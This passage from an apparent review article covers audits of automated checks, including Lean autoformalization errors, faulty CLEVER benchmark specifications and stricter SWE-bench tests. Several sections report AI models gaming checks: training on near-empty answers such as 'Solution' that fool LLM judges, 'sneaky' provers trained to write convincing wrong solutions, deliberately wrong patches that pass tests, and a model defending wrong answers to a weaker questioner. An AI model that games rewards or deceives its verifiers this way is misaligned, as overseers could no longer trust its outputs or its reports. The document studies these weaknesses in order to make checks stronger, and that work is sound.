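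Two researchers who knew the course judged the steps from 23 study sessions, and the instructor settled disagreements. The system had translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully (2%), but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, it had corrected the student's mistake, even though Guo and colleagues had instructed the model to preserve the student's meaning when it was wrong. For example, a student who forgets to transpose a matrix may multiply matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean won't compile that statement, so the system revises it until it compiles, and the easiest revision is to add the missing transpose.

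The overall rate of unfaithful translation, about 3.5%, would hide this problem. A check on reasoning matters most when the reasoning is wrong, and the system was most likely to change incorrect steps when translating them. An auditor who tested such a system only on correct proofs would miss most of the effect.

In *Beyond Compilation*, compiler feedback also increased the number of translations that compiled but that the judges rejected. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 access to Lean's error messages and no other tool, that number rose from 9 to 76. The total number that compiled rose from 54 to 203, and the number that the judges accepted rose from 45 to 127.

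The students were fairly good at noticing unfaithful translations. Their verdicts matched the experts' on 87% of faithful steps and 83% of unfaithful ones, which implies a false-acceptance rate of about 17%. The students knew what the steps meant because they had written them, so someone checking another person's theorem might do worse. False alarms are a problem when most translations are faithful. At these rates, students who checked every step would object to about 33 of the 40 unfaithful translations and about 145 of the faithful ones.

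### Proving two different answers

You can find some errors without comparing the two texts. If a problem has only one answer but Lean accepts proofs of two different answers to the same formal statement, the statement must be wrong. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, give the example of a problem about how many children can share 12 candies if each child gets 4. The answer is 3, but the translation required only that the answer divide 12, so Lean accepts proofs of both 3 and 6.

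The test used 626 competition-style problems with unique answers. Three translation models wrote the formal statements, leaving a slot for the answer. Two small provers then received eight candidate answers for each statement, one of them correct, and made ten attempts each. The procedure flags a statement if Lean accepts two different answers.

Lean accepted at least one answer for 46% of all statements, and the test flagged 5.4% of all statements. The test could not flag any of the 54% for which the provers found no proof. Among statements with an accepted proof, it flagged about 12%. This share was about 9% on MATH-500 but about 60% on problems from AIME 2025, a much harder competition.

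To check whether the flagged statements were unfaithful, Lin and colleagues pooled 225 of them from this and related experiments and showed them to Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. Both models called 187 unfaithful and 17 faithful, and they did not agree on the other 21. The researchers then told the models that Lean had accepted two answers for each of the 17 and asked why they thought those statements were faithful. Both models changed all 17 verdicts, but the question was leading, so the reversals add little evidence. The two proofs are much better evidence. They show that a statement is unfaithful as long as the problem has a unique answer and the two accepted values really differ.

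The researchers also read some of the statements that models had labeled faithful, and describe a specific error in each of 15. Most of the 15 have assumptions that contradict each other. One problem defines an operation on complex numbers and states that applying it to $z$ and $z$ gives $z^2 + 40$. The translation used ordinary multiplication instead, so it assumed that $z^2 = z^2 + 40$, or $0 = 40$. Anything follows from a false assumption, so Lean accepted both 0 and 25 as the answer. In another example, the translation of a polynomial division left out the rule that the remainder must have a lower degree than the divisor, so any quotient satisfied it.

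The test can't catch an error that leaves exactly one answer provable. If the translation of the candy problem had said that each child gets 6, only the answer 2 would be provable, and the statement would pass. The flagged share also depends on whether the prover can find the second proof. In a separate comparison with five attempts per statement, the smaller prover, trained to look for proofs that work for two answers, flagged 2.7% of statements. Leanstral, a far larger prover without that training, flagged 1.9%.

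A stronger translator, GPT-5.6 Sol, made fewer detectable errors. In another experiment, where it wrote the statements, the test flagged 11 of the 626 problems (1.8%), and about 1% of the answers that Lean accepted were wrong.

### Proving equivalence with a reference statement

If someone has already written a trusted formal statement, a prover can try to show that a new translation is equivalent to it. This is a problem for theorems, because any two true statements imply each other. Zhang and colleagues therefore accepted a proof of "A implies C" only if it used A.

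One test compared 40 translations that an expert had confirmed with other accepted translations of the same statements. The procedure proved 113 of the 183 pairs equivalent. These included all 46 pairs that differed only in formatting and naming, but only 67 of the 137 that were worded differently. The other 70 are unresolved.

Equivalence makes more sense for program specifications, since two specifications are equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy them. CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 Python exercises adapted from HumanEval, uses equivalence to check specifications. People wrote a reference specification in Lean for each exercise. A model must write its own specification from the description and prove it equivalent to the reference. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the reference.

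### Half of CLEVER's reference specifications were wrong

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three AI agents on CLEVER, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. When an agent could not prove two specifications equivalent because they differed, it had to decide whether one of them was wrong or both were fair readings of the description, and to support its decision with an argument or a counterexample. The final verdicts came from Claude's runs, which the researchers inspected. One report of an error in the reference was enough to flag it. Claude's results for the 161 entries were:

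| Verdict | Entries |
|---|---|
| The reference specification is wrong | 80 |
| The reference relies on a faulty helper function | 1 |
| The reference is sound, and Claude proved a specification equivalent to it | 65 |
| The reference is sound, but the description has another fair reading | 13 |
| Claude produced no valid specification | 2 |

Sosso and colleagues sent their findings to the CLEVER team, who reviewed and accepted all of them, including the 80 errors and the 13 entries with more than one reading. The other two agents, whose results did not affect the verdicts, reported an error in 77 of the 81 faulty entries. The evidence for the 65 sound references is weaker because a model can repeat a mistake in the reference and then prove the two specifications equivalent, which happened in three runs.

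In 48 of the 80 wrong references, the mistake was in how the author used Lean. The most common mistake, in 15 references, was writing "and" instead of "if … then". For example, a specification for the factorial function should require that if $n$ is at least 0, the result is $n!$. With "and", it requires every input to be at least 0, which no program can make true of −1, so it rejects every program, including correct ones. Another 12 references lacked parentheses, which changed how Lean grouped the conditions. In 21, the author had misread the task.

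Other errors make a specification too weak, so wrong programs can pass. Claude wrote programs and proved that they met the reference for 104 entries, but 34 of those references were faulty. Some of those 34 programs may be correct, but the proofs don't show that they do what the description asks. Claude proved a program for 13 of the 17 entries whose kind of error typically weakens a specification, compared with 21 of the other 64 faulty entries.

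It is not always clear whether a reference is wrong or just reflects an unusual reading of the exercise. One exercise asks for a program that swaps upper and lower case. The reference requires only that each output letter have the opposite case to the input letter, so a program that turns "cat" into "DOG" would satisfy it. Sosso and colleagues list this among the 80 errors, though elsewhere they call it an uncommon but defensible reading.

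### What an equivalence proof can miss

CLEVER's definition of equivalence has a gap of its own. Write $P(f, x)$ if program $f$ meets the first specification on input $x$, and $Q(f, x)$ if it meets the second. A model has to prove that

$$\text{for all } f: \quad \big(\text{for all } x,\ P(f,x)\big) \iff \big(\text{for all } x,\ Q(f,x)\big).$$

If no program can satisfy either specification, the equivalence holds regardless of their content, because both sides are false for every $f$. Suppose one specification requires a list of $n$ zeros for every integer $n$, and the other requires a list of $n$ ones. No list has length −1, so neither can be satisfied, and a model could prove them equivalent even though they require different outputs for $n = 3$. Claude proved two such vacuous equivalences on faulty entries. Comparing the specifications one input at a time would prevent this, as would requiring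 an example program that satisfies each of them.

False rejections were much more common. Claude wrote at least one specification that the audit counted as valid for 159 of the 161 entries, but it could prove one equivalent to the reference for only 67. Most of the difference comes from faulty references. Among the 80 entries with sound references, Claude wrote a valid specification for 78 and could prove one equivalent for 65. The 13 entries that make up the difference are those with a second fair reading. For example, one exercise requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy without saying whether a single-digit month is allowed. Asking Claude for up to four different readings of each unsolved exercise helped with only four more of the entries with sound references.

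### Why random testing flagged only 18 entries

An easier way to examine specifications is property-based testing, in which a program generates random values and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) describes LeetProof, a system that writes Lean specifications and programs and uses this method to test the specifications. The test is similar to the one in Lahiri's tool but doesn't use formal proofs. For each test case, the specification must permit the input and accept the known answer, and a random search must find no other answer that the specification accepts.

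One task is to decide whether a list is a rotation of a sorted list. A draft specification required the list to have this property if the program returned "true". The search found that the draft also accepted "false" for [1, 2, 3], where the right answer is "true". Because the draft put no condition on "false", a program that always returned it would have passed.

Feng and colleagues found defects in roughly 10% of the reference specifications in CLEVER and a similar benchmark, VERINA. Sosso and colleagues report that the method flagged 18 entries in CLEVER, 16 of which had specifications that were too weak.

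Much of the gap between 18 and 80 probably comes from the choice of inputs. Test cases use valid inputs, but many of CLEVER's errors appear only on invalid ones. The factorial specification with "and" passes all three checks for $n = 5$ because it accepts only 120. It is wrong only when $n$ is negative, and no sensible test case would use a negative $n$. The 15 entries with this error and another seven that set impossible requirements for invalid inputs could account for about a third of the gap.

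The random search can also miss a wrong answer that the specification allows, and the specification then passes. The tests compare a specification with a few known answers, whereas the agents compared it with the whole description, so an agent can notice that a specification leaves out the empty list even if no test case includes one.

Random testing and the audit may be closer in their estimates of false acceptances than their counts of 18 and 80 suggest. A specification lets wrong programs through only if it is too weak, while one that no program can satisfy causes false rejections. Random testing found 16 specifications that were too weak, and the audit put 17 entries in categories that typically weaken a specification. These may not be the same entries, and 17 is probably too low because some of the missing parentheses also removed a requirement.

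## Searching deliberately for wrong outputs that pass

Archived submissions and rule-generated mutants aren't designed around the check being audited, so they can reveal only the weaknesses they happen to trigger. An auditor can instead design wrong outputs to pass that check, using each rejection to decide what to try next.

A single success proves that the check can accept a wrong output on that task, however unlikely the output was. A failed search proves much less, because a better searcher might have succeeded. Unless a test suite covers every possible input, some wrong program will pass it, such as one that stores the right results for the tested inputs and returns nonsense for the rest. With unlimited effort, a search would succeed on nearly every task, so the share of successes mostly measures how much effort it takes to find a wrong output that passes.

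Suppose that one attempt on task $i$ has a probability $a_i$ of producing a wrong output that the check accepts. With $k$ independent attempts on each of $n$ tasks, the expected share of tasks with a known wrong pass is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-(1-a_i)^k\right).$$

If 10 of 100 tasks have an $a_i$ of 50%, 40 have 5% and 50 have 0.1%, one attempt per task would give a share of about 7%, ten attempts 27% and a hundred attempts 55%, all with the same test suites. Useful feedback makes the share rise faster because it makes later attempts more likely to succeed than earlier ones. Auditors therefore need to report the searcher and the feedback as well as the number of attempts.

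### A new input or a new wrong program

Searching for a wrong program that the check accepts is different from searching for an input that exposes such a program. In the leap-year example, `year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900` is a wrong program that the improved suite accepts, and 2100 is an input that exposes it.

Searching for inputs on which accepted programs fail gives a minimum for how many of them are wrong. If the programs are a model's real submissions, this is a minimum for the model's own accepted errors. A search for wrong programs that pass shows what the check would accept, even if no model has submitted anything like them. *SWE-ABS* (2026) combines the two searches. It builds plausible wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests to reject them.

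In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) search for inputs that show an accepted program is wrong. A search succeeds when it finds a "witness test", which must check something the task requires, pass on the gold solution and fail on the accepted program. If the gold solution fails too, the test probably expects the wrong result. If the task never asked for the behaviour, the program may differ harmlessly from the gold solution. One AI agent writes the tests, and another judges them again, using only the task description to decide what the program had to do.

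A program built to fool a check needs the same kind of evidence, because passing the check doesn't show that the program is wrong.

### The audit loop

1. Before seeing any results, choose the tasks, the searcher, the number of attempts and the feedback that the searcher will get.
2. Have the searcher propose an output that is meant to be wrong.
3. Run the check with its normal settings.
4. If the check accepts the output, confirm independently that it is wrong, for example with a witness test or an expert's judgment.
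5. If the check rejects the output, or the output turns out to be correct, give the searcher the agreed feedback and ask for a revision.
6. Stop at the first confirmed success or when the budget runs out. Record every attempt, including any that did not run.

Step 4 is easy to skip because the searcher was told to produce something wrong, but a language model that tries to write a subtly wrong program may write a correct one by accident, and the check is then right to accept it. Behaving differently from the gold solution doesn't prove that a program is wrong. Yao and colleagues describe an earlier tool, PatchDiff, that looks for such differences. Reviewers could confirm as incorrect only 28.6% of the differing patches they examined, and they could not judge most of them.

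The auditor should also decide in advance whether to count outputs that pass by tampering with the check. A program that overwrites its own tests reveals a security problem rather than a gap in test coverage.

### Rajan's audit of two coding benchmarks

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) searched for wrong programs on SWE-bench Verified. In this benchmark, models fix real problems in open-source Python projects, and the projects' tests decide whether each fix works. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches that were supposed to be incorrect but still pass. It had no feedback in the first round but could use the logs of earlier failures in the second and third.

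Rajan also tried 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection for training coding models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. Here Claude had one attempt per task.

| Benchmark | Search | Tasks on which a patch passed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | first round only | 9 of 49 (18%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | three rounds, with feedback | 14 of 49 (29%) |
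| R2E-Gym | one attempt | 4 of 16 (25%) |

The two extra rounds raised the number of successes on SWE-bench Verified by more than half. That whole search cost about $6 in model fees, so a determined searcher could afford a much larger one. The R2E-Gym figure excludes one task where the model call failed and three where Claude's patch could not be applied. If those three count as failed attempts, the share is 4 of 19, or 21%.

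These figures depend on the patches being wrong, and the evidence for that is thin. Rajan calls the SWE-bench patches "Docker-verified", but this means only that the project's tests ran in an isolated environment and passed. The paper describes no separate step to confirm that each patch was incorrect. A small follow-up examined eight pairs, each with a patch and a new test meant to reject it. In one pair, the gold solution passed the test and the patch failed it. In six, the test failed on the gold solution, and in the last, the test could not run, so these seven pairs give no evidence about whether their patches were wrong. Most of the patches may well be wrong, since Claude was trying to make them so, but 14 is a count of suspected wrong passes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes the result as a "known-incorrect patch" passing, which is a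 stronger claim than the evidence in Rajan's paper supports.

Of the 14 tasks, six come from Astropy and eight from Django, two of the benchmark's twelve projects. Rajan notes in the limitations section that all 49 audited tasks came from those two. The audit therefore provides no evidence about whether the other ten projects have better tests, and it doesn't support Rajan's reading that "at least 28.5%" of the benchmark can be exploited.

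Rajan also looked for signs that AI systems benefit from the weak tests. Among tasks that developers had rated as similarly difficult, 134 submitted systems had pass rates that were on average 14.14 percentage points higher on the 14 flagged tasks than on the other 35. The 95% interval of 11.80 to 16.48 points is much too narrow, because it was calculated as if the systems were 134 separate studies, although all of them attempted the same 49 tasks. If the flagged tasks happen to be easier for some unrelated reason, nearly every system will do better on them, and adding more systems won't correct for that. As a rough illustration, if tasks' average pass rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 19 points in either direction between 14 tasks and 35 others.

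Even a real gap would not show that the systems had submitted wrong patches, because a simple bug may be easy to fix correctly and also have few tests. Someone would have to examine the patches that passed to find out whether any were wrong.

Rajan then had a model write new tests for 11 tasks with low quality scores. A language model that read the tests but did not run them judged that they repaired 10 of the 11 tasks. When Rajan repeated the procedure and first ran each new test on the gold solution, the gold solution failed 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (62%). One test in the earlier set required a function that encodes HTML characters to decode them instead. Adding such tests would make a suite reject correct patches.

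After the faulty tests were discarded and replacements requested, the procedure counted 9 of the 11 tasks as repaired. That number is also uncertain, because a language model still decided whether each remaining test would reject the wrong patch.

### Training a model to write convincing wrong solutions

Rajan's searcher was an existing model given instructions. In an earlier experiment at OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model specifically to be the searcher (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). They used school maths problems with known answers, so a program could confirm that a solution's final answer was wrong.

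The researchers trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions were correct. They also trained a larger model, the prover, to write solutions that the verifier would accept, rewarding it for correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. In each new round, they trained a fresh verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds, then trained the prover against it.

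Kirchner and colleagues measured a verifier's robustness by how many training steps a sneaky prover needed to fool it, and this number generally rose from round to round. After the initial round, none of their three kinds of attack succeeded within 8,000 steps when the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power. When it had a thousandth, two of them kept succeeding until the fourth round. Reporting a search this way is useful because the result includes how long the search ran. The result still covers only those three attacks, which Kirchner and colleagues say are far from a complete set.

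The researchers also showed the sneaky solutions to people. According to the paper's abstract, people became less accurate at judging these solutions as training went on, which would mean they accepted more of the wrong ones. This result comes from a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed. Ten people had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue could explain the decline, but practice can't, because it should have made them more accurate on later rounds.

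The main study was much larger, with 75 people making almost 16,000 judgments at 45 seconds each. It tested solutions from the helpful role, which people judged more accurately in later rounds. It left out the sneaky solutions, so the experiment gives no reliable estimate of how often people accept wrong solutions written to convince them.

Later work has mostly addressed a different issue, which is that the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution to be easier to check. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the originals. They kept the sneaky role and found that fooling the verifier took longer in the second round than in the first,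 but they did not test the solutions on people.

### Near-empty answers to model judges

When no simple rule can compare an answer with the reference answer, developers often ask a language model to judge whether they match. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) accidentally discovered a weakness in such judges while training a model by reinforcement learning. The model's answers suddenly shrank to a few words, such as "Solution", with no solution after them. The judge was accepting these answers, so training had made them more common.

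Zhao and colleagues then tested ten near-empty answers, including single punctuation marks and opening phrases, on several judges and five sets of questions. Nobody needs an expert to confirm that a colon is the wrong answer to a maths problem, so the doubt about Rajan's patches doesn't arise here. These are the false-acceptance rates on one set of general questions:

| Judge | Average of the ten answers | Most successful answer |
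|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

They also trained judges to reject answers that consist only of an opening sentence. These judges accepted almost none of the ten test answers, even though those answers were not in the training examples.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) replaced the fixed list with a search for short strings that judges accept. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set, the judge accepted at least one string from the resulting pool on more than 90% of the questions. The median string worked on only about 30%, so much of the difference comes from having many attempts, with 936 strings in the pool for one combination. One of the judges that Zhao and colleagues had made robust accepted almost none of the original ten answers, but it accepted at least one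 of the new strings on 2% to 10% of questions.

The strings worked less well when Li and colleagues added them to a wrong solution instead of submitting them alone. The average false-acceptance rate was then 58% for the most susceptible judge and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges.

Newer judges are not all better. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested 14 patterns of this kind on two Qwen models released in 2026. One model accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems. The other accepted one pattern, a single symbol, on 85% of problems but almost never accepted the rest. Averaging over the 14 patterns would make the second judge look fairly safe.

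### From success under attack to ordinary use

Lyu and colleagues also measured how often a model produces these patterns when nobody is trying to fool the judge. They found 19 in a small Qwen model's 174,760 responses to maths problems, or about one in 9,200. A judge could accept all of these patterns and still make almost no errors of this kind in ordinary use.

What matters in training is the combination of the two rates. If a model produces a pattern in a share $p$ of its responses and the judge accepts the pattern with probability $f$, then a training step with $N$ responses rewards about

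$$N \times p \times f$$

of them. Lyu and colleagues call this the pattern's exposure. At the natural rate, all 14 patterns together would earn fewer than 0.03 rewards per step of 256 responses, even with a judge that accepted everything. The researchers therefore first taught the model to produce the patterns more often, then trained it against seven judges. The model learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first one it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-acceptance rate in only six.

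In some further runs, they taught the model just two patterns. In four of these runs, the model first exploited the pattern that the judge accepted less often (61% against 90% in one pair, and 69% against 86% in the other), because it produced that pattern about four to six times as often as the other. The experiment used one small model and mostly artificial starting frequencies. Its results also predict only which pattern comes first, and in some runs a pattern that the judge accepted more often took over later.

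A weakness that rarely shows up naturally can still do harm in training, because rewards can make a rare output common. The model Zhao and colleagues were training began producing its empty phrases without any such preparation. In Li and colleagues' experiments with an unprotected judge, training collapsed in five of ten runs on one set of maths problems.

A check can also accept deliberate attacks less often than ordinary mistakes. In simulations for their work on interactive proofs, Zhang and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong answer to each of 198 graduate-level science questions. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned Sonnet and decided whether to accept the answer. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers (6%), or 18 (9%) when Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model. But when Sonnet was trying to answer correctly, Haiku accepted 7 of Sonnet's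 47 wrong first answers (15%).

With only seven acceptances, the difference could be due to chance. Question difficulty is also a plausible explanation. Sonnet's honest mistakes were presumably on hard questions, where Haiku would also struggle, while its deliberate ones covered every question, including easy ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that testing two fixed strategies does not establish an upper limit on what an adaptive prover could achieve.

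A confirmed success therefore supports the claim that a check has a particular weakness, and a success rate shows how often one searcher found such weaknesses within its budget. Neither measures the false-acceptance rate on a model's ordinary errors or the share of its accepted outputs that are wrong. Developers who train a model against a check should take even a rare exploit seriously, because training is a search with a very large budget. Someone deciding whether to trust a finished model's accepted outputs needs a sample of those outputs.

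## Re-examining accepted outputs with a stronger automatic check

One way to look for errors in a sample of accepted outputs is to run a stricter check on them. The stricter check may be too slow for everyday use, or auditors may have built it for the purpose. The audit has four steps:

1. Collect outputs that the original check accepted, and keep this set fixed.
2. Confirm that the stricter check accepts the gold solution, and run it several times to find tests whose results vary.
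3. Run it on the collected outputs and count the new rejections.
4. Decide which rejections are deserved. A rejection is deserved if the output breaks a requirement of the task, and undeserved if the new test is faulty or requires something that the task left open.

The first three steps are mostly computation, but the fourth takes human judgment. How thoroughly it was done varies a lot across the audits below.

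### What a new rejection proves

An output must pass every test in a suite to be accepted, so adding tests can shrink the accepted set but never enlarge it. Bad tests can shrink it too, so a lower pass rate is not in itself evidence that the outputs were wrong.

Let $R$ be the number of accepted outputs that the new tests reject, and $U$ the number of those rejections that are undeserved. The original accepted set contains at least $R - U$ wrong outputs. If the new tests are all correct, $U$ is zero and $R$ is a lower bound, since the tests may still miss errors. If $U is unknown, the true number may be above or below $R$. Suppose the new tests reject 100 of 1,000 accepted outputs, and 60 of the rejections are deserved. If the tests also miss 30 wrong outputs, the true number is 90, which is below $R$. If they miss 80, it is 140.

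However, if the new tests replace the old ones instead of being added to them, the new check can accept outputs that the old one rejected. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which supplies about 105 extra tests per exercise. In Zhang's training runs, 987 of the 70,431 outputs that passed the extra tests (1.4%) failed the original ones, so the extra tests on their own are not strictly stronger.

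The outputs also have to stay the same when the check is strengthened. Wu and colleagues point out that rerunning a repair system with more tests may lead it to different patches, or use up the time it needed to find a correct one. Comparing pass rates before and after would mix these effects with the effect of stricter judging.

### From repair audits to HumanEval+

This method predates coding models. In 2015, several groups re-examined patches from early automatic repair programs, which changed code until it passed a test suite. Qi, Long and colleagues re-ran archived patches and, according to Wu and colleagues, found that some had failed the intended tests and others had passed while breaking the software. In one set-up, the patched program helped determine whether it passed its own tests. Martinez and colleagues read 84 accepted patches for Java bugs and judged only 11 to be correct.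 Smith and colleagues used a second suite withheld from the repair programs, and found that patches by novice programmers, like those from the repair programs, could fit the first suite too closely.

HumanEval+ applied the idea to code written by language models in 2023, with about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval. Its developers generated inputs with a language model and by mutating existing inputs, removed any that the task did not permit, and took the expected results from a reference solution.

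A stricter check can get its strength from several sources:

- **More inputs**, as in HumanEval+ and MBPP+.
- **The project's full tests**, when a benchmark runs only some of the tests that the developers keep.
- **Comparison with the gold solution** on the same inputs, which is called differential testing.
- **Tests aimed at mutants**, which auditors write to reject wrong programs that pass the existing suite.

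All of these except the project's own tests usually rely on the gold solution for the expected results. If the gold solution has a bug, or makes an arbitrary choice that the task didn't require, the new tests can turn it into a requirement.

### Running all of a project's tests

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software problems that Rajan audited, checks each patch using only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, not the project's whole test suite. A patch can therefore break another part of the project and still pass.

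Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured how often SWE-bench accepts wrong patches. They ran every available test file in each project on all 877 patches that the benchmark had accepted from three coding tools. They ignored tests of coding conventions, such as one that looks for trailing spaces. To remove unreliable tests, they ran the relevant ones 20 times on the gold solution.

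The full tests rejected 68 patches, or 7.8%. One of them changed how Django, a web framework, encodes session data in an old format. Django's existing function for decoding that format could no longer read the result. Developers had already written a test for this, but the benchmark did not run it.

These rejections are convincing because the developers wrote the tests for their own purposes and the gold solution passed them. Counting them would lower the tools' pass rates by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points. The fix requires more computing time but no new tests.

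### Comparing accepted patches with the gold solution

Existing tests can't reveal an error in behaviour that nobody has tested. Wang and colleagues therefore built PatchDiff, which looks for inputs on which an accepted patch and the gold solution behave differently:

1. Run the project's tests and record which functions lead to the code that either patch changed.
2. Choose up to ten functions that developers' tests call directly, preferring those closest to the changed code.
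3. Give a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and ask for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
4. Repair tests that fail with both patches, for up to two rounds.
5. Run each remaining test 20 times with each patch. Keep it if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. Combined with the results of the full tests, this gives:

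| | Difference found | No difference found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the project's full tests | 45 | 23 | 68 |
| Passes them | 215 | 594 | 809 |
| Total | 260 | 617 | 877 |

The two checks overlap in only 45 patches, so neither can replace the other. The top row also gives a rough measure of how often PatchDiff misses wrong patches. Of the 68 patches that the full tests had shown to be wrong, PatchDiff found no difference for 23, or about a third. It may have missed a similar share of the other wrong patches, so the 594 patches that neither check flagged may not all be correct.

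Aiming the tests at the two patches seems to help find differences between them. On 133 patches that older test generators could handle, PatchDiff found differences for 56, while two general-purpose generators found none. The comparison puts those two generators at a disadvantage, because one produced tests for only 3 of the patches and the other for only 40.

### Why a difference is not an error

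Wang and colleagues picked 77 of the 260 differing patches and reviewed them by hand, using the problem description, the project's code and the test results. They judged 22 to be wrong (the 28.6% mentioned earlier) and 4 to be right, and left 51 unresolved.

An accepted patch for SymPy, a mathematics library, differed from the gold solution in a way that was clearly an error. With automatic evaluation turned off, SymPy rejected points with whole-number coordinates because it misidentified the coordinates as imaginary. The gold solution corrected the test for imaginary numbers. The accepted patch skipped that test whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy would then accept a point with a coordinate that really was imaginary. Like this patch, half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else.

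In the unresolved cases, the problem description was not specific enough to determine which behaviour was right. In one case, saving a Matplotlib figure to a file failed because part of the figure, its canvas, could not be saved. The accepted patch left the canvas empty after the figure was loaded, while the gold solution kept it available. The description required only that saving work. Of the four correct patches, two differed from the gold solution because it included a change unrelated to the problem, and two differed from it only on inputs the program was never meant to handle.

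Any estimate depends heavily on how the 51 unresolved cases are counted. Wang and colleagues combined their sample with the patches that only the full tests had caught, and estimated that about 11% of accepted patches were wrong, counting every unresolved patch as correct. If all the unresolved patches were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. Both figures leave out any errors among the 594 unflagged patches.

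Earlier work on Java patches shows that comparison with a gold solution can also correct human labels. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which randomly generated tests flagged 16 of 257 patches that researchers had labelled correct. Ten of those labels turned out to be wrong. The other six flags were false alarms, caused by invalid inputs or peculiarities of the reference patch. More than a third of the flags were therefore false alarms, even though the bugs were small and well defined.

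### UTBoost and the program that reads the results

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also used differential testing but counted a patch as wrong only after human review. They used GPT-4o to write new tests for SWE-bench tasks. When an accepted patch and the gold solution gave different results, two of the researchers read the tests and patches and decided together whether the original tests were inadequate.

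One task is to make Seaborn, a plotting library, fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test removes values from both variables. The new test removes them from only one, so the two columns have different lengths. An accepted patch stopped with an error on this input.

Yu and colleagues found 26 tasks with inadequate tests in SWE-bench Verified. Coding agents had 584 accepted patches on those tasks, and the new tests rejected 92 of them (15.7%). They could identify a task as inadequate only if at least one accepted patch failed the new tests. The 15.7% therefore excludes accepted patches on all other tasks and can't be used as an estimate for the whole benchmark.

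Yu and colleagues found almost as many errors without writing any tests. SWE-bench uses a program to read the log of each test run and work out which tests passed. In Django's logs, a test's name and its description can be on separate lines, and the program sometimes recorded the description as the name, which left some tests without a usable result. Fixing the program changed the test records for 271 of the 500 tasks and exposed 79 wrongly accepted patches. Together, this fix and the added tests exposed 169. Auditors should check that the original suite ran as intended before they strengthen it, or they may blame missing tests for errors caused by the software that runs the tests or reads their results.

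### The two stages of SWE-ABS

*SWE-ABS*, mentioned in the previous section for its search for wrong patches, is the most extensive attempt to strengthen SWE-bench Verified. It uses GPT-5 for most of the process, which has two stages.

The first stage looks for code that the tests don't reach. GPT-5 reads the problem description, the gold solution and the original tests, and writes additional tests. It then loosens any of its tests that are tied too closely to the gold solution, such as those that require the exact wording of an error message. Next, a program finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed code or depend on it. If the tests miss any of those lines, GPT-5 writes more tests to run them.

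The second stage looks for errors in code that the tests do run. GPT-5 writes up to two mutants per task, which should be wrong but pass the original tests. Three language-model judgments then decide by majority whether each mutant is relevant to the problem and whether it is equivalent to the gold solution. What happens next depends on the result:

| Mutant | Passes the first-stage tests | Fails the first-stage tests |
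|---|---|---|
| Not equivalent | GPT-5 adds a test to reject it | no change needed |
| Equivalent | no change needed | GPT-5 loosens the test that rejected it |

In one task's file format, the word "NO" marks missing data in any mix of upper and lower case. A mutant recognised "NO" and "no" but not "No", and passed because the tests used only the first two. The equivalence judgment is needed because mutants are not always wrong. In another case, GPT-5 explained in detail how its mutant would misbehave, but its code differed from the gold solution only in a missing comment. On 100 mutants, the models' verdicts agreed with human ones 98% of the time.

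GPT-5's initial tests rejected at least one accepted patch on 190 tasks. The second stage raised this to 198 by covering the missed lines and to 251 by using the mutants. Running more of the code did little by itself, which is consistent with the earlier comparison of coverage and mutation scores.

### One in five accepted patches

The SWE-ABS researchers applied the finished tests to 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents at the end of 2025. They also ran UTBoost on the same patches, which gives a direct comparison:

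| Added tests | Tasks with a new rejection | Patches rejected | Average fall in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 of 500 | 105 (1.0%) | 0.70 points |
| *SWE-ABS*, without 53 tasks whose tests needed repair | 206 of 500 | 1,683 (15.2%) | 11.22 points |
| *SWE-ABS*, after the repairs | 251 of 500 | 2,184 (19.8%) | 14.56 points |

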